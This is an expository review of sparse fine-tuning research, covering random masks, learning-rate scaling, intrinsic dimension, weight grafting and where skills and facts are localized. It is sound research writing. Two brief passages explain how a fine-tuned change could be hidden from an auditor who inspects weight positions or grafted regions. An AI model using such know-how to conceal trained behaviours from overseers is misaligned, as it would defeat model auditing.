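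Sparse training could in principle be much faster. The gradient of a single weight needs only one column of the layer's inputs and one column of the gradients at its outputs, so a program could skip the frozen weights. But graphics cards are built to multiply whole blocks of numbers and are inefficient when the positions are scattered, so SpIEL and Super compute the full gradient of each matrix. RoSA's positions cluster, leaving about half of all rows and columns empty, and Nikdan and colleagues wrote special code to take advantage of this. RoSA still took 1.7 to 2 times as long as LoRA.

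Choosing weights in blocks might suit the hardware better. When Liu and colleagues made LIFT select 4 by 4 blocks instead of single weights, its average arithmetic score stayed at 73.7. They did not measure whether this made training faster.

### Opposite rules that both work

LIFT trains weights that are large in a simplified matrix, PaFi trains the smallest weights, and SIFT trains those with the largest gradients. All three have matched or beaten full fine-tuning on at least one model. Liu and colleagues did not test the smallest weights, and Ilin and colleagues did not test LIFT, so neither study shows which of the two choices is better. The studies also trained different shares of the weights, about 5% for LIFT and 0.26% for Super-Tuning on the 8B model.

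In a shorter run on the 1B model, Ilin and colleagues compared opposite ends of the same ranking. Training the weights with the highest Wanda scores gave an average of 36.8%, and training those with the lowest gave 37.3%, up from 12.6% before training. The best learning rate for the low-scoring weights was twice that for the high-scoring ones. At least in that run, the model could learn about equally well through either of two non-overlapping sets of weights, as long as each had a suitable learning rate. The choice of weights can matter more, as SIFT's poor result on the 1B model shows.

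Several of these rules also don't depend on the task. PaFi's mask and LIFT's first mask depend only on the pretrained weights, and Super chooses its mask using general web text. When Ilin and colleagues chose Super's mask using mathematics problems instead, the score hardly changed (37.1%, compared with 37.3% for web text). A model can therefore learn arithmetic even when the weights to be trained were chosen without arithmetic data. An auditor who lists the changed positions in such a model may learn which selection rule its developers used, but nothing about what they trained it to do.

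## Random masks: does it matter which weights are chosen?

Many of the results so far show that a model can learn a task when only the weights in some set S can change. This establishes that S is sufficient for learning the task. It doesn't establish that S is necessary, meaning that the model can't learn the task with S frozen, or that S is unique, meaning that no other set of similar size would do as well. These results alone therefore don't show that the capacity to learn the task lies in S.

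A model with three weights shows the difference. Suppose it solves its task whenever the changes to its weights satisfy

δ₁ + 2δ₂ + 3δ₃ = 6

The updates (6, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 2) all work. Changing any one of the three weights is enough, so none of them is necessary. A researcher who trained only the third weight would find the whole change there, but only because the other two were frozen.

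Random masks are a simple test of uniqueness because they are chosen without using the task or the model. They also help test necessity, because a random mask at 1% density contains only about 1% of the weights in any given S. If training with that mask succeeds, the model has learned the task with nearly all of S frozen. In earlier comparisons, random masks mostly performed worse than chosen ones, although random selection kept most of the gain from lottery-ticket sparse fine-tuning.

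### Random masks with tuned learning rates

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, gave random masks a better chance by tuning their learning rates. They fine-tuned three sizes of OPT, a family of language models from Meta, on eleven datasets with 1,000 training examples each. Eight of the datasets come from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and the other three are SST-2, SQuAD and DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic. The masks covered the query and value matrices of the attention layers and stayed fixed during training. Xu and Zhang tried six learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.1, and averaged three runs. The table gives the average score over all eleven datasets:

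| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Random, 0.1% | Random, 0.01% | Random, 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million weights | 62.36 | 62.04 | 62.06 | 60.59 | 57.03 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion weights | 70.16 | 70.81 | 70.88 | 70.34 | 66.68 |
| OPT, 13 billion weights | 75.82 | 75.86 | 75.83 | 76.06 | 75.15 |

At 0.001% density, the largest model lost less than a point, while the smallest lost more than five. Xu and Zhang conclude that larger models tolerate sparser masks. However, 0.001% is about 130,000 weights in the largest model and only 1,250 in the smallest. With roughly 130,000 trained weights each (0.1% density for the smallest model, 0.01% for the middle one and 0.001% for the largest), all three models came within a point of full fine-tuning. The number of trained weights therefore seems to matter more here than their share of the model.

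One-point differences between the averages in this table mean little, because a single dataset can cause them. On the largest model, the average fell from 76.57 at 10% density to 75.49 at 5%, and a 13-point drop on one dataset, CB, more than accounts for the change. Losses on a single dataset can also be much larger than the loss in the average. At 0.001% density, the F1 score on SQuAD fell from 62.4 to 41.9 on the smallest model, but only from 87.3 to 86.0 on the largest.

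Very sparse masks sometimes fell behind full fine-tuning when there was more training data. MultiRC, a SuperGLUE reading test, has 27,300 training examples. With 1,000 of them, the 1.3-billion-weight model scored 68.8 at 0.01% density and 67.6 with full fine-tuning. With all 27,300, it scored 74.5 at 0.01% density and 81.2 with full fine-tuning. A random mask at 0.1% density reached 80.1, ahead of LoRA at 78.3. On SST-2, with 67,300 examples, even the 0.001% mask came within 0.3 points of full fine-tuning, so a large dataset doesn't always require many weights.

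The results also carried over to other models. On Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, a 0.001% mask scored 95.5 on SST-2, where full fine-tuning scored 94.7, and 83.0 on RTE, where full fine-tuning scored 85.9. On an image model, a 0.01% mask lost 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.4 on RESISC45, a set of aerial photographs.

Xu and Zhang also tried masks made of whole columns of a matrix. These scored lower than masks of scattered random weights, and their scores fell faster as density dropped. Part of the success of random masks may therefore come from spreading the changes evenly.

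### Why sparser masks need larger steps

The best learning rate rose steeply as the masks became sparser. On SST-2 with Llama 2, it was 0.000001 for full fine-tuning, 0.001 for a 0.1% mask and 0.05 for a 0.001% mask. On some OPT tasks, the sparsest masks worked best at 0.1, a rate at which the other methods diverged.

To see why, suppose a model's output is the sum of 10,000 weights and has to rise by 1. The loss is half the squared gap between the output and its target. With every weight free and a learning rate of 0.0001, one step moves each weight by 0.0001 and closes the gap. With only one weight free, the same learning rate closes 0.01% of the remaining gap per step, so less than a tenth of the original gap is closed after 1,000 steps. A learning rate of 1 would close the gap in one step when one weight is free, but with all 10,000 free, any rate above 0.0002 would make training diverge.

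Xu and Zhang analyse the general case with overparameterised linear regression, which fits a linear model with far more weights than training examples. Let X be the table of inputs, with one row for each of n examples and one column zⱼ for each weight, and let y be the list of targets. With a mask m, the loss is

L(δ) = (1/2n) ‖y − X(m ⊙ δ)‖²

Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. For this loss, the nonzero curvatures are the eigenvalues of

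(1/n) Σⱼ mⱼ zⱼ zⱼᵀ

A random mask keeps each term of the sum with probability p, so the sum is on average p times what it would be with every weight free. Xu and Zhang prove that the eigenvalues stay close to this expectation when there are enough weights. Gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, so the learning rate can be about 1/p times as high with a mask of density p.

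The mask also moves the solution further away. Starting from zero, gradient descent finds the shortest δ that fits the data, and its squared length is

‖δ‖² = yᵀ (Σⱼ mⱼ zⱼ zⱼᵀ)⁻¹ y ≈ (1/p) yᵀ (X Xᵀ)⁻¹ y

The length therefore grows by a factor of about 1/√p. With p = 0.0001, the solution is about 100 times further from the starting point than in full fine-tuning. Each trained weight moves about 10,000 times as far, but only one weight in 10,000 is trained. In the case with 10,000 weights, the full update has length 0.01 and the single-weight update has length 1, which is the same factor of 100.

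This approximation requires many more trained weights than examples. Real networks are also not linear, and the experiments used AdamW, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of the size of its gradient. The conclusion is still similar, because a weight that has to move 1/p times as far in the same number of steps needs steps about 1/p times as large.

Measurements on OPT agree with the direction of both effects. On SST-2, sparser masks lowered the curvature and left the trained weights further from the pretrained ones. When Xu and Zhang kept the learning rate low but trained for longer, the scores of sparse masks kept rising, so the low scores after short training came from slow progress rather than a lack of capacity. A sparser update changes fewer weights but changes each one much more, so it is not gentler.

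### Were earlier random masks undertrained?

Random masks may have performed worse in some earlier comparisons because their learning rates were too low. If the loss in the three-weight model is half the squared gap between δ₁ + 2δ₂ + 3δ₃ and 6, then with a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the third weight alone closes 90% of the gap, while one step on the first alone closes 10%. With a learning rate of 1, one step on the first weight closes the gap completely, while steps on the third overshoot by more each time. A researcher who used 0.1 for both would conclude that the third weight was much better, although either weight alone can solve the task exactly.

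Masks that favour large gradients, such as the FISH Mask, pick weights like the third one, so they should work at learning rates close to those for full fine-tuning. By the regression argument, a random mask at 0.5% density would need a rate about 200 times as high. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Panda and colleagues tuned the rate for their random masks, so their chosen masks may have done better partly because they learned faster. Repeating the comparisons with a separately tuned rate for each mask would test this inference.

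Tuning the rate for each method doesn't remove every difference. When Ilin and colleagues did this, training randomly chosen weights beat full fine-tuning on their 8-billion-weight model but fell well behind it on their 1-billion-weight model.

### Intrinsic dimension

The finding that an almost arbitrary restriction leaves enough room to learn is older than these experiments. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained a short list v of d numbers and used a fixed random projection P to spread it over all the weights:

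θ′ = θ + P(v)

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of trained values, d, that gives a satisfactory solution. Aghajanyan and colleagues count a solution as satisfactory if it reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning, so if full fine-tuning scores 85%, the solution must score at least 76.5%. An ordinary projection matrix for RoBERTa-large with d = 1,000 would take 1.42 terabytes to store, so they used a structured random projection that can be computed without storing the matrix. In the version shown here, some of the d values set how strongly each layer changes.

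| Model | MRPC (3,700 examples) | QQP (363,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

These figures are upper bounds, because a better projection might need fewer numbers. But the 90% threshold is lenient. For example, 90% of an 85% score is 76.5%. On a two-way task where guessing scores 50%, that is only about three quarters of the improvement from guessing to 85%.

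Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks during pretraining. The dimension fell steadily as pretraining went on, even though pretraining included none of these tasks. Easy tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, had lower intrinsic dimensions than ANLI, a set of inference questions that is difficult for such models. Pretraining seems to leave the weights at a point from which many directions lead to a solution.

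In the three-weight model, the solutions form a plane in three-dimensional space, and almost any line through the starting point crosses it. A random mask restricts the search to lines along the axes, and a random projection restricts it to lines in other directions. Both can reach a solution even though they are chosen without regard to where the solutions are. However, the projection changes nearly every weight, so the 207 numbers for RoBERTa-large describe an update with a density of about 100%. A low intrinsic dimension means that the task needs few adjustable numbers, but it doesn't show which weights should change.

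### Learning with thirteen numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) took this idea much further with reinforcement learning. Its method, TinyLoRA, starts from the strongest patterns in each weight matrix and trains a short list of numbers that recombines them in fixed random ways. Many matrices can share a list, so the smallest version trains a single number for the whole model. Like the random projection, TinyLoRA is not a sparse mask, because training those few numbers changes most of the weights.

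On GSM8K, reinforcement learning with 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers it reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model in supervised training has to learn every detail of the example answers, relevant or not. In reinforcement learning, the only useful new information is whether each of the model's own answers was correct, at most one bit per answer.

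The 15-point gain in the first experiment probably exaggerates what the model learned. In a second experiment, with MATH problems for training and a different prompt format, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. Some of the gain in the first experiment may therefore have come from learning how to present answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer.

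On harder tests, training 13 numbers did not match full fine-tuning. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 40.3 before training, 50.1 with 13 trained numbers, 53.2 with 196 and 55.2 with full fine-tuning. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training 196 numbers gave only 29% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. So a very small update can be enough when the model is already close to solving the task, but these results don't show that 13 numbers (26 bytes) can store a new skill.

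### Twenty random masks in reinforcement learning

In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) applied random masks to reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The tasks were mathematics problems and Alphabet Sort, where the model sorts a list of names and then sorts it again after more names arrive. For each model they drew 20 random masks at 1% density and trained with each for 100 or 150 steps. Nearly all the masks matched or beat full fine-tuning.

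Adewuyi and colleagues measure overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of weights two masks share divided by the number in either. It averaged about 0.005, as chance predicts. Two random 1% masks should share 0.01% of all the weights and together cover 1.99%, and 0.01/1.99 is about 0.005. The low overlap follows from how they drew the masks, but they also found that masks with so little in common worked about equally well. They call this the Multiple Ticket Hypothesis, in contrast to the single winning ticket that Frankle and Carbin's method searches for.

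They then tried sparser masks, drawing five random masks at each density. Performance stayed close to full fine-tuning down to about 0.05% density. It dropped sharply at 0.01%, which is about 49,000 weights in the smaller model and 150,000 in the larger. Sparse runs also collapsed more often during training. At 1% density, random masks did better than training weights only in the first layer or only in the last, so placement mattered here too.

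The learning rates fit the regression argument down to 0.1% density. The rate was 0.000001 for full training, 0.0001 at 1% density and 0.001 at 0.1%, which is exactly the full-training rate multiplied by 1/p. At 0.01% density the formula predicts 0.01, but Adewuyi and colleagues used 0.001 for the smaller model and 0.004 for the larger. A higher rate may have made training unstable at this density, and the drop in scores could reflect this instability as well as a shortage of trainable weights.

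They explain the success of random masks with the Fisher information matrix F. Reinforcement learning of this kind changes the model's output probabilities only slightly at each step, so an update Δ has to satisfy approximately

½ ΔᵀFΔ ≤ K

for some small K. They assume that only r directions in F have much effect on the outputs, and that each of these directions is spread over many weights. Under these assumptions, a random set with enough more than r weights can approximate any useful update.

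The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that random masks work. The estimate of r, about 44, came from gradients at 150 training steps. Because 150 gradients can span at most 150 directions, the method could only give a tiny number compared with the model's 490 million weights. The estimate also doesn't predict the threshold, since the model failed with around 49,000 trained weights, roughly a thousand times the estimated r. The assumption that each direction is spread over many weights is also doubtful in general, since Song and colleagues found a layer of RoBERTa-large in which 1% of the entries held 99% of the gradient.

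### Arbitrary rows and columns

In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim about slices, which are groups of neighbouring rows or columns of a weight matrix. Under their Universal Winning-Slice Hypothesis, any sufficiently wide slice of a pretrained matrix is a "local winner": training it alone reduces the loss. They also hypothesise that training a small set of slices across the layers can match full fine-tuning.

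The first part is easy to meet, because changing almost any weight with a nonzero gradient can reduce the loss a little. Some parameters fail even this, such as BERT's key biases, whose gradient is always zero. The claim about collections of slices is more important, and Kowsher and colleagues support it with two observations. Different slices of the same matrix have similar spectra, so none is much weaker than the others. A pretrained model's internal signals also vary mostly along a few directions that are useful for the task, so a slice that overlaps with those directions can learn.

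Three experiments tested the hypothesis. Wherever a slice of five rows or columns was in the matrix, its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of a reference slice's. Slices with the highest, lowest, or mixed Wanda scores performed almost identically to each other and to randomly selected slices. Finally, a lottery-ticket procedure identified good and bad subnetworks, and slices from the bad ones did about as well as slices from the good ones.

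The fine-tuning method, SliceFine, trains one slice of each chosen matrix for a few hundred steps, freezes it with its new values, and moves on to another. On five arithmetic tests with a Llama model of 3 billion weights, its best version averaged 82.1, compared with 80.3 for LoRA, and trained fewer than half as many parameters at a time. The finished update includes every slice it trained, so these scores don't show that one arbitrary slice is enough. Moving the slice also consistently worked better than keeping it in place.

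Kowsher and colleagues found that scattered random masks were competitive in accuracy but slower than slices and used more memory. Xu and Zhang had found that masks made of columns did worse than scattered weights. The results may differ because Kowsher and colleagues' slices move, or because the studies trained different numbers of weights, since Xu and Zhang's column masks lost the most at very low densities.

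### When the choice still matters

The strongest recent evidence for choosing weights carefully also comes from reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, updating only a fixed set of weights with the highest Fisher scores. Training 0.1% of the weights achieved 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% achieved 99%. Random masks of the same size did substantially worse at every density. Before training, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher scores included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients, compared with 1% for a random set.

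This result and the Multiple Ticket Hypothesis could both hold, although they seem to contradict each other. Adewuyi and colleagues raised the learning rate a hundredfold or more for their random masks, and in the three-weight model a shared rate is enough to make equally capable weights look very different. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues is therefore evidence against random masks themselves only if those masks had their own suitable learning rate. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the set of weights that supports learning "need not be unique". A Fisher mask can reliably find one good set even if there are many others.

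The size of the budget matters when researchers choose whole components instead of single weights. Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *MechSparse*, used several rules to decide which attention heads and feed-forward blocks of an 8-billion-weight model should receive LoRA adapters. One rule used activation patching, which copies a component's output from a run on the original text into a run on an altered text and measures how far this restores the original answer. The task was to extract names from Swahili text in a strict format. The scores are F1, on a scale from 0 to 1:

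| Selection rule | Budget 0.25% | Budget 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 0.539 | 0.604 |
| Activation patching | 0.511 | 0.583 |
| Largest weights | 0.496 | 0.614 |
| Random | 0.433 | 0.600 |
| Fisher score | 0.338 | – |

At the smaller budget, the best rule beat random selection by 0.106. At the larger one, the best rule led by only 0.014, and random selection did better than activation patching. The larger budget was tested with one run instead of three and a looser prompt, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. On translation from English to Swahili, four rules, including random selection, scored within 0.3 BLEU points of each other, though all four scored only around 11.

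The Fisher rule's low score shows that a poor selection rule can be worse than random selection. The activation patching result bears more directly on the argument about location, because this rule finds components that help to produce a particular answer, yet those were not the best components to train. Ha Xuan and colleagues suggest that much of the score depended on the fixed output format, which components with strong activations handle for any input. The parts of a model that compute something may differ from the parts where training can most easily improve it.

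The choice of weights also matters more for harder or less familiar tasks. On the full MultiRC dataset, random masks needed a higher density to come close to full fine-tuning. Kowsher and colleagues similarly needed wider slices for unfamiliar kinds of data and for heavily pruned models. When a task requires more weights but the budget stays the same, using part of that budget on weights that contribute little hurts performance more.

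Another reason to choose weights deliberately is to protect existing abilities. Training a random selection of weights may teach the network a new task but damage its other abilities, because the selection does not depend on what those weights already do. Adewuyi and colleagues suspect that random masks cause more forgetting in reinforcement learning, but they did not test this. Xiong, Cheng and Fu (2026), in *Source-Prior-Driven Selective Adaptation for Efficient Diffusion Model Finetuning*, tested a similar idea on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. They learned which weights they could remove with little harm to general image quality, then trained only those weights on a new style.

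With 12 million trainable weights, the learned mask did slightly better than two random masks on KID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images on which lower is better. For the new style, the learned mask scored 20.1, a random mask over the same types of layer 20.9, and a random mask over all layers 22.9. For general images, the scores were 5.7, 6.1 and 6.0 respectively, but the standard deviations were about 4, so this is weak evidence that the learned mask protects old abilities.

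If nearly any random 1% of the weights can learn a task, a developer who wants to hide a change from an auditor can keep it out of the weights where the auditor expects to find it. An unchanged layer would then be poor evidence that the model has not learned a behaviour that the layer usually supports.

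## Grafting: finding a few weights that carry a fine-tuned skill

Full fine-tuning leaves no mask behind. Nearly every weight it may change has moved, most of them only slightly. Grafting is a way to find out which of those changes matter. It copies the fine-tuned values of a few weights into the pretrained model, keeps every other weight at its pretrained value, and tests what the combined model can do. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi, Zhao and Arora used grafts to look for the place where a newly learned skill sits. With m as the mask and δ as the difference vector from full fine-tuning, the grafted model is

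θ_graft = θ + m ⊙ δ

Grafting copies the fine-tuned values without further training, whereas LT-SFT trains its chosen weights a second time and lets them take new values. In the three-weight model, which solves its task when δ₁ + 2δ₂ + 3δ₃ = 6, full fine-tuning by gradient descent moves the weights by about 0.43, 0.86 and 1.29, which contribute 0.43, 1.71 and 3.86 to the total. Grafting the third weight alone gives only 3.86, but training it alone would move it by 2 and solve the task exactly. A set of weights that trains well on its own can therefore work poorly when grafted, because its fine-tuned values depend on changes to the other weights.

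### Searching for the mask

Panigrahi and colleagues begin with a base mask b, which contains the 0.001% of weights that moved most. They then give every weight a trainable number Sᵢ and compute the mask as

m = b ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − b) ⊙ σ(S)

Every σ(Sᵢ) starts close to 0, so m starts close to b. Raising Sᵢ adds a weight that was outside the base mask and removes one that was inside it. The search takes 100 gradient steps on the task's loss and adjusts only S. For a weight outside the base mask, the slope of the loss is

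gᵢ δᵢ σ′(Sᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the grafted model's loss with respect to that weight, and σ′ is the slope of σ. So the search adds weights whose fine-tuning change would lower the current graft's loss. At the start σ′ is tiny, which probably explains the learning rate of ten million. The finished masks cover at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500.

### How much a graft recovers

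The main experiments used RoBERTa-base on 13 classification tasks. Panigrahi and colleagues phrased each task as filling in a missing word, froze the embedding layer and trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), usually on 4,096 examples per class. The grafts averaged 91.3 on six single-sentence tasks, compared with 92.0 for full fine-tuning, and 80.9 on six sentence-pair tasks, compared with 84.3. Each of these grafts kept at least 95% of the full model's score. With only 64 examples per class, the grafts for three tasks fell slightly below 95%.

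The table compares ways of choosing the weights for a graft. In AG News, the task is to sort news articles into four topics. The QQP scores are F1 scores.

| Weights with fine-tuned values | SST-2 | AG News | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 79.6 |
| Learned mask, 0.01% | 92.4 | 91.1 | 84.7 | 76.3 |
| Highest Fisher scores, 0.01% | 90.8 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 57.0 |
| Random, 0.01% | 77.8 | 65.8 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
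| Random, 1% | 78.7 | 67.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |

Keeping 95% of the full score is less impressive than it sounds, because the pretrained model already earns much of that score. On SST-2, a random graft at 0.01%, which is practically the pretrained model, keeps 84% of it. Measured against the random-graft baseline, the learned masks still recovered all of the improvement on SST-2, 94% on AG News, 91% on QNLI and 88% on QQP, using only 8,500 weights.

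Random grafts did almost nothing, even at 1% density, but this isn't evidence that a random region can't learn the task. A random graft transfers only about 1% of the change that fine-tuning made. Training lets the same weights move much further, and random masks at that density learn well that way.

The result also depended on how the model was trained. After fine-tuning with AdamW, Panigrahi and colleagues found no sparse graft that performed well on the two tasks they tried. They could find such grafts when they added a small L1 penalty on the weights' movement during fine-tuning. AdamW moves weights by similar amounts whatever the size of their gradients, so it probably spreads a skill's changes over many more weights. GPT-2 needed denser masks than RoBERTa (0.05% of weights), and RoBERTa itself needed denser masks (0.03%) when trained on up to 50,000 examples per class.

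### Retraining the same weights

As a control, Panigrahi and colleagues reset the weights in each learned mask to their pretrained values and trained only those. The retrained models scored 92.2 on SST-2, 91.2 on AG News, 87.4 on QNLI and 78.1 on QQP, slightly better than the grafts on three of the four. The researchers conclude that the weights in each mask form a sub-network that can be trained on its own.

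This comparison did not include a retrained random mask of the same size. Since Xu and Zhang's random 0.01% masks came within two points of full fine-tuning on a model of similar size, many other regions might have passed the retraining test too.

### Confidence and unfamiliar data

Grafted models were better calibrated than fully fine-tuned ones, meaning their confidence was closer to their accuracy. Calibration error measures this by grouping predictions with similar confidence and averaging the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. If a model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and 85 are right, the gap for that group is 10 points. Grafting cut the error from 7.5 to 2.5 points on the single-sentence tasks and from 13.2 to 3.6 on the sentence-pair tasks.

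Grafts also performed better than the full model on data unlike the training data. After training on MPQA, which contains opinions from news articles, the full model scored 74.2 on Yelp reviews and the graft scored 83.7. After training on QNLI, the full model scored 62.1 on SNLI, an inference task like MNLI, and the graft scored 80.1. Retraining the QNLI region gave only 66.4 on SNLI, so different values for the same weights can generalise quite differently. Grafting made little difference when the new data resembled the old, as with two sets of film reviews.

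Panigrahi and colleagues take this as a sign that grafts capture the core of a skill and leave out quirks of the dataset. On QNLI, the full model got every training example right but only 88% of the test examples, while a graft's training and test scores differed by about one point. However, moving all the weights part of the way back to their pretrained values is simpler and gives some of the same benefit. This did better than grafting on one pair of datasets and worse on another. Some of the gain may therefore come from staying close to the pretrained model, regardless of which weights change.

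Grafts are a problem for auditors because they leave out some of what fine-tuning changed. On the sentence-pair tasks, the graft and the full model gave different answers about one time in nine. The mask search selects weights only for performance on the chosen task, so if the same fine-tuning introduced a second behaviour, the weight changes that produce it could all be outside the mask.

### Several skills in one model

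Panigrahi and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on eight tasks together and searched for a separate mask for each task. The masks had few weights in common, but a small overlap is expected by chance, since two random sets of 8,500 weights out of 85 million would share only about one. But masks for similar tasks, such as two kinds of review or two sets of inference questions, shared more weights than other pairs did.

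In a model fine-tuned on several tasks at once, a graft for one task mostly helped that task and its close relatives. Combining the masks of several tasks kept about 70% of the improvement on those tasks, and ten more steps of adjustment raised this to about 80%. The help sometimes went only one way. The region for MRPC helped with QQP, but the region for QQP didn't help with MRPC, although both tasks are about paraphrases. The model had localised regions even after training with AdamW and no penalty, perhaps because learning several tasks at once separates their regions.

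*Localize-and-Stitch*, by He, Hu and colleagues, uses grafts to merge models that were fine-tuned separately. It finds them with a simpler search, in which the mask is σ(S), a penalty on the mask's sum keeps it sparse, and a final step rounds each entry to 0 or 1. At 1% density, the grafts averaged 80.4 on twelve language tasks, against 81.1 for the full fine-tuned models, and 89.5 on eight image tasks, against 90.5. For GPT2-XL, they recovered 95% of the fine-tuned model's average score on three tests. One of these was MMLU, where the fine-tuned model scored only 27.3% and guessing gives 25%.

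To merge the models, He and colleagues add all the masked changes to the pretrained weights and average them wherever masks overlap:

| Method | 12 language tasks | 8 image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 81.1 | 90.5 |
| Plain average of all weights | 56.3 | 65.8 |
| AdaMerging | 63.7 | 80.1 |
| Most-moved 5%, stitched | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| Learned 1%, stitched | 75.9 | 79.9 |

AdaMerging, which learns how much each layer of each model should count, needs the unlabelled test set and took about 16 times as long on the language tasks. Selecting the weights that moved most, which requires no data or search, achieved 87% of the learned masks' gain over plain averaging on language and 58% on images. Much of the benefit on language therefore seems to come from merging fewer changes at fuller strength, which may also have helped the sparse merges by Arnob and colleagues.

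### Taking the region away

A graft shows that a set of changes is sufficient, given the values that fine-tuning produced. To test whether the set is also necessary, one can start from the fine-tuned model and reset only the region:

θ_removed = θ + (1 − m) ⊙ δ

Panigrahi and colleagues did not report this test, and its outcome can't be inferred from the graft. Suppose the three-weight model counts as correct whenever its total reaches 2. Grafting the third weight gives 3.86, and resetting it leaves 2.14 from the other two, so the model is correct either way. The third weight is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and the other two form a second, non-overlapping region that is also sufficient. If the total has to reach 3, the graft still works but resetting the third weight breaks the model, so whether a region is necessary depends on the threshold as well as on the weights.

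In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion weights to answer factual questions from memory, then reset the weights that had moved most. Undoing up to 90% of the total change did no harm, and in some cases the score rose by more than 10%, so the largest changes were not necessary. But the pretrained models already knew many of the answers, and training on more than 240 examples often lowered the scores, so the resets may have repaired damage from fine-tuning rather than left a newly learned skill intact.

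In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models, including Gemma and Llama 3, on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in a film. Their method switches between pretrained and fine-tuned weights as the model processes a sentence. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer gave accuracy close to the fully fine-tuned model's. Using them everywhere except those two places left accuracy near zero, even though an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

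The two places together were both sufficient and necessary. Sometimes one was enough, which suggests two partly redundant routes to the same fact. The routes also differed between models. GPT2-XL did much better than the others when only the last token used pretrained weights. In Gemma and Llama 3, further swaps traced most of the last-token route to the feed-forward networks and attention output matrices in the final quarter of the model. This does localise the route, but to a step in the computation and some very large matrices rather than to a few thousand weights.

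### A second region, and a search that learns

The grafts based on Fisher scores come closest to testing whether a different region would also work. At 0.1% density they scored 91.5 on SST-2, 82.4 on AG News, 81.3 on QNLI and 73.8 on QQP. Learned masks of the same size scored 92.5, 90.8, 86.0 and 78.2. The Fisher grafts recovered between 61% and 94% of the improvement from fine-tuning, although they shared only about 4% to 12% of their weights with the learned masks. Those shared weights may account for a disproportionate part of the recovered improvement. Repeating the search with the learned masks' weights excluded would settle this.

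Some of the learning may also happen in the search for which weights to graft. Radiya-Dixit and Wang had already adapted BERT to tasks only by choosing which weights to set to zero. There are about 2 to the power of 125,000 ways to choose 8,500 weights out of 85 million, so a mask can hold up to about 125,000 bits of information. That is more than enough to store the labels of 8,192 examples in a two-way task, which take at most 8,192 bits. The small gap between a graft's training and test scores suggests that the mask doesn't store these labels, but it could still hold general information about the task.

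Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) show in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* that searching for attention heads to remove can improve a language model's arithmetic without any fine-tuning. They tested removing each head on 2,000 arithmetic problems, then tried every combination of up to three from the best ten and kept the best one. On 1,000 other problems, this raised the accuracy of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, from 70.4% to 83.5%, and that of Llama-3.2-3B from 68.0% to 74.3%. The search didn't use these problems, so the gain isn't an accident of the search data.

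A similar effect could inflate a graft's score. One control would be to shuffle the entries of δ among the weights and repeat the search. If the shuffled changes also yielded a good graft, the skill would have come from the search rather than fine-tuning.

### Where a fact sits and where to change it

If a skill or fact is stored in a particular part of a network, that part should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that garbles the subject's name with random noise. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then measured how much of the lost probability they could restore by patching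 a few neighbouring layers at a time.

Hase and colleagues then used ROME, a method that changes one feed-forward matrix, to replace each fact with a false one. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME succeeds at almost every layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points even with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do".

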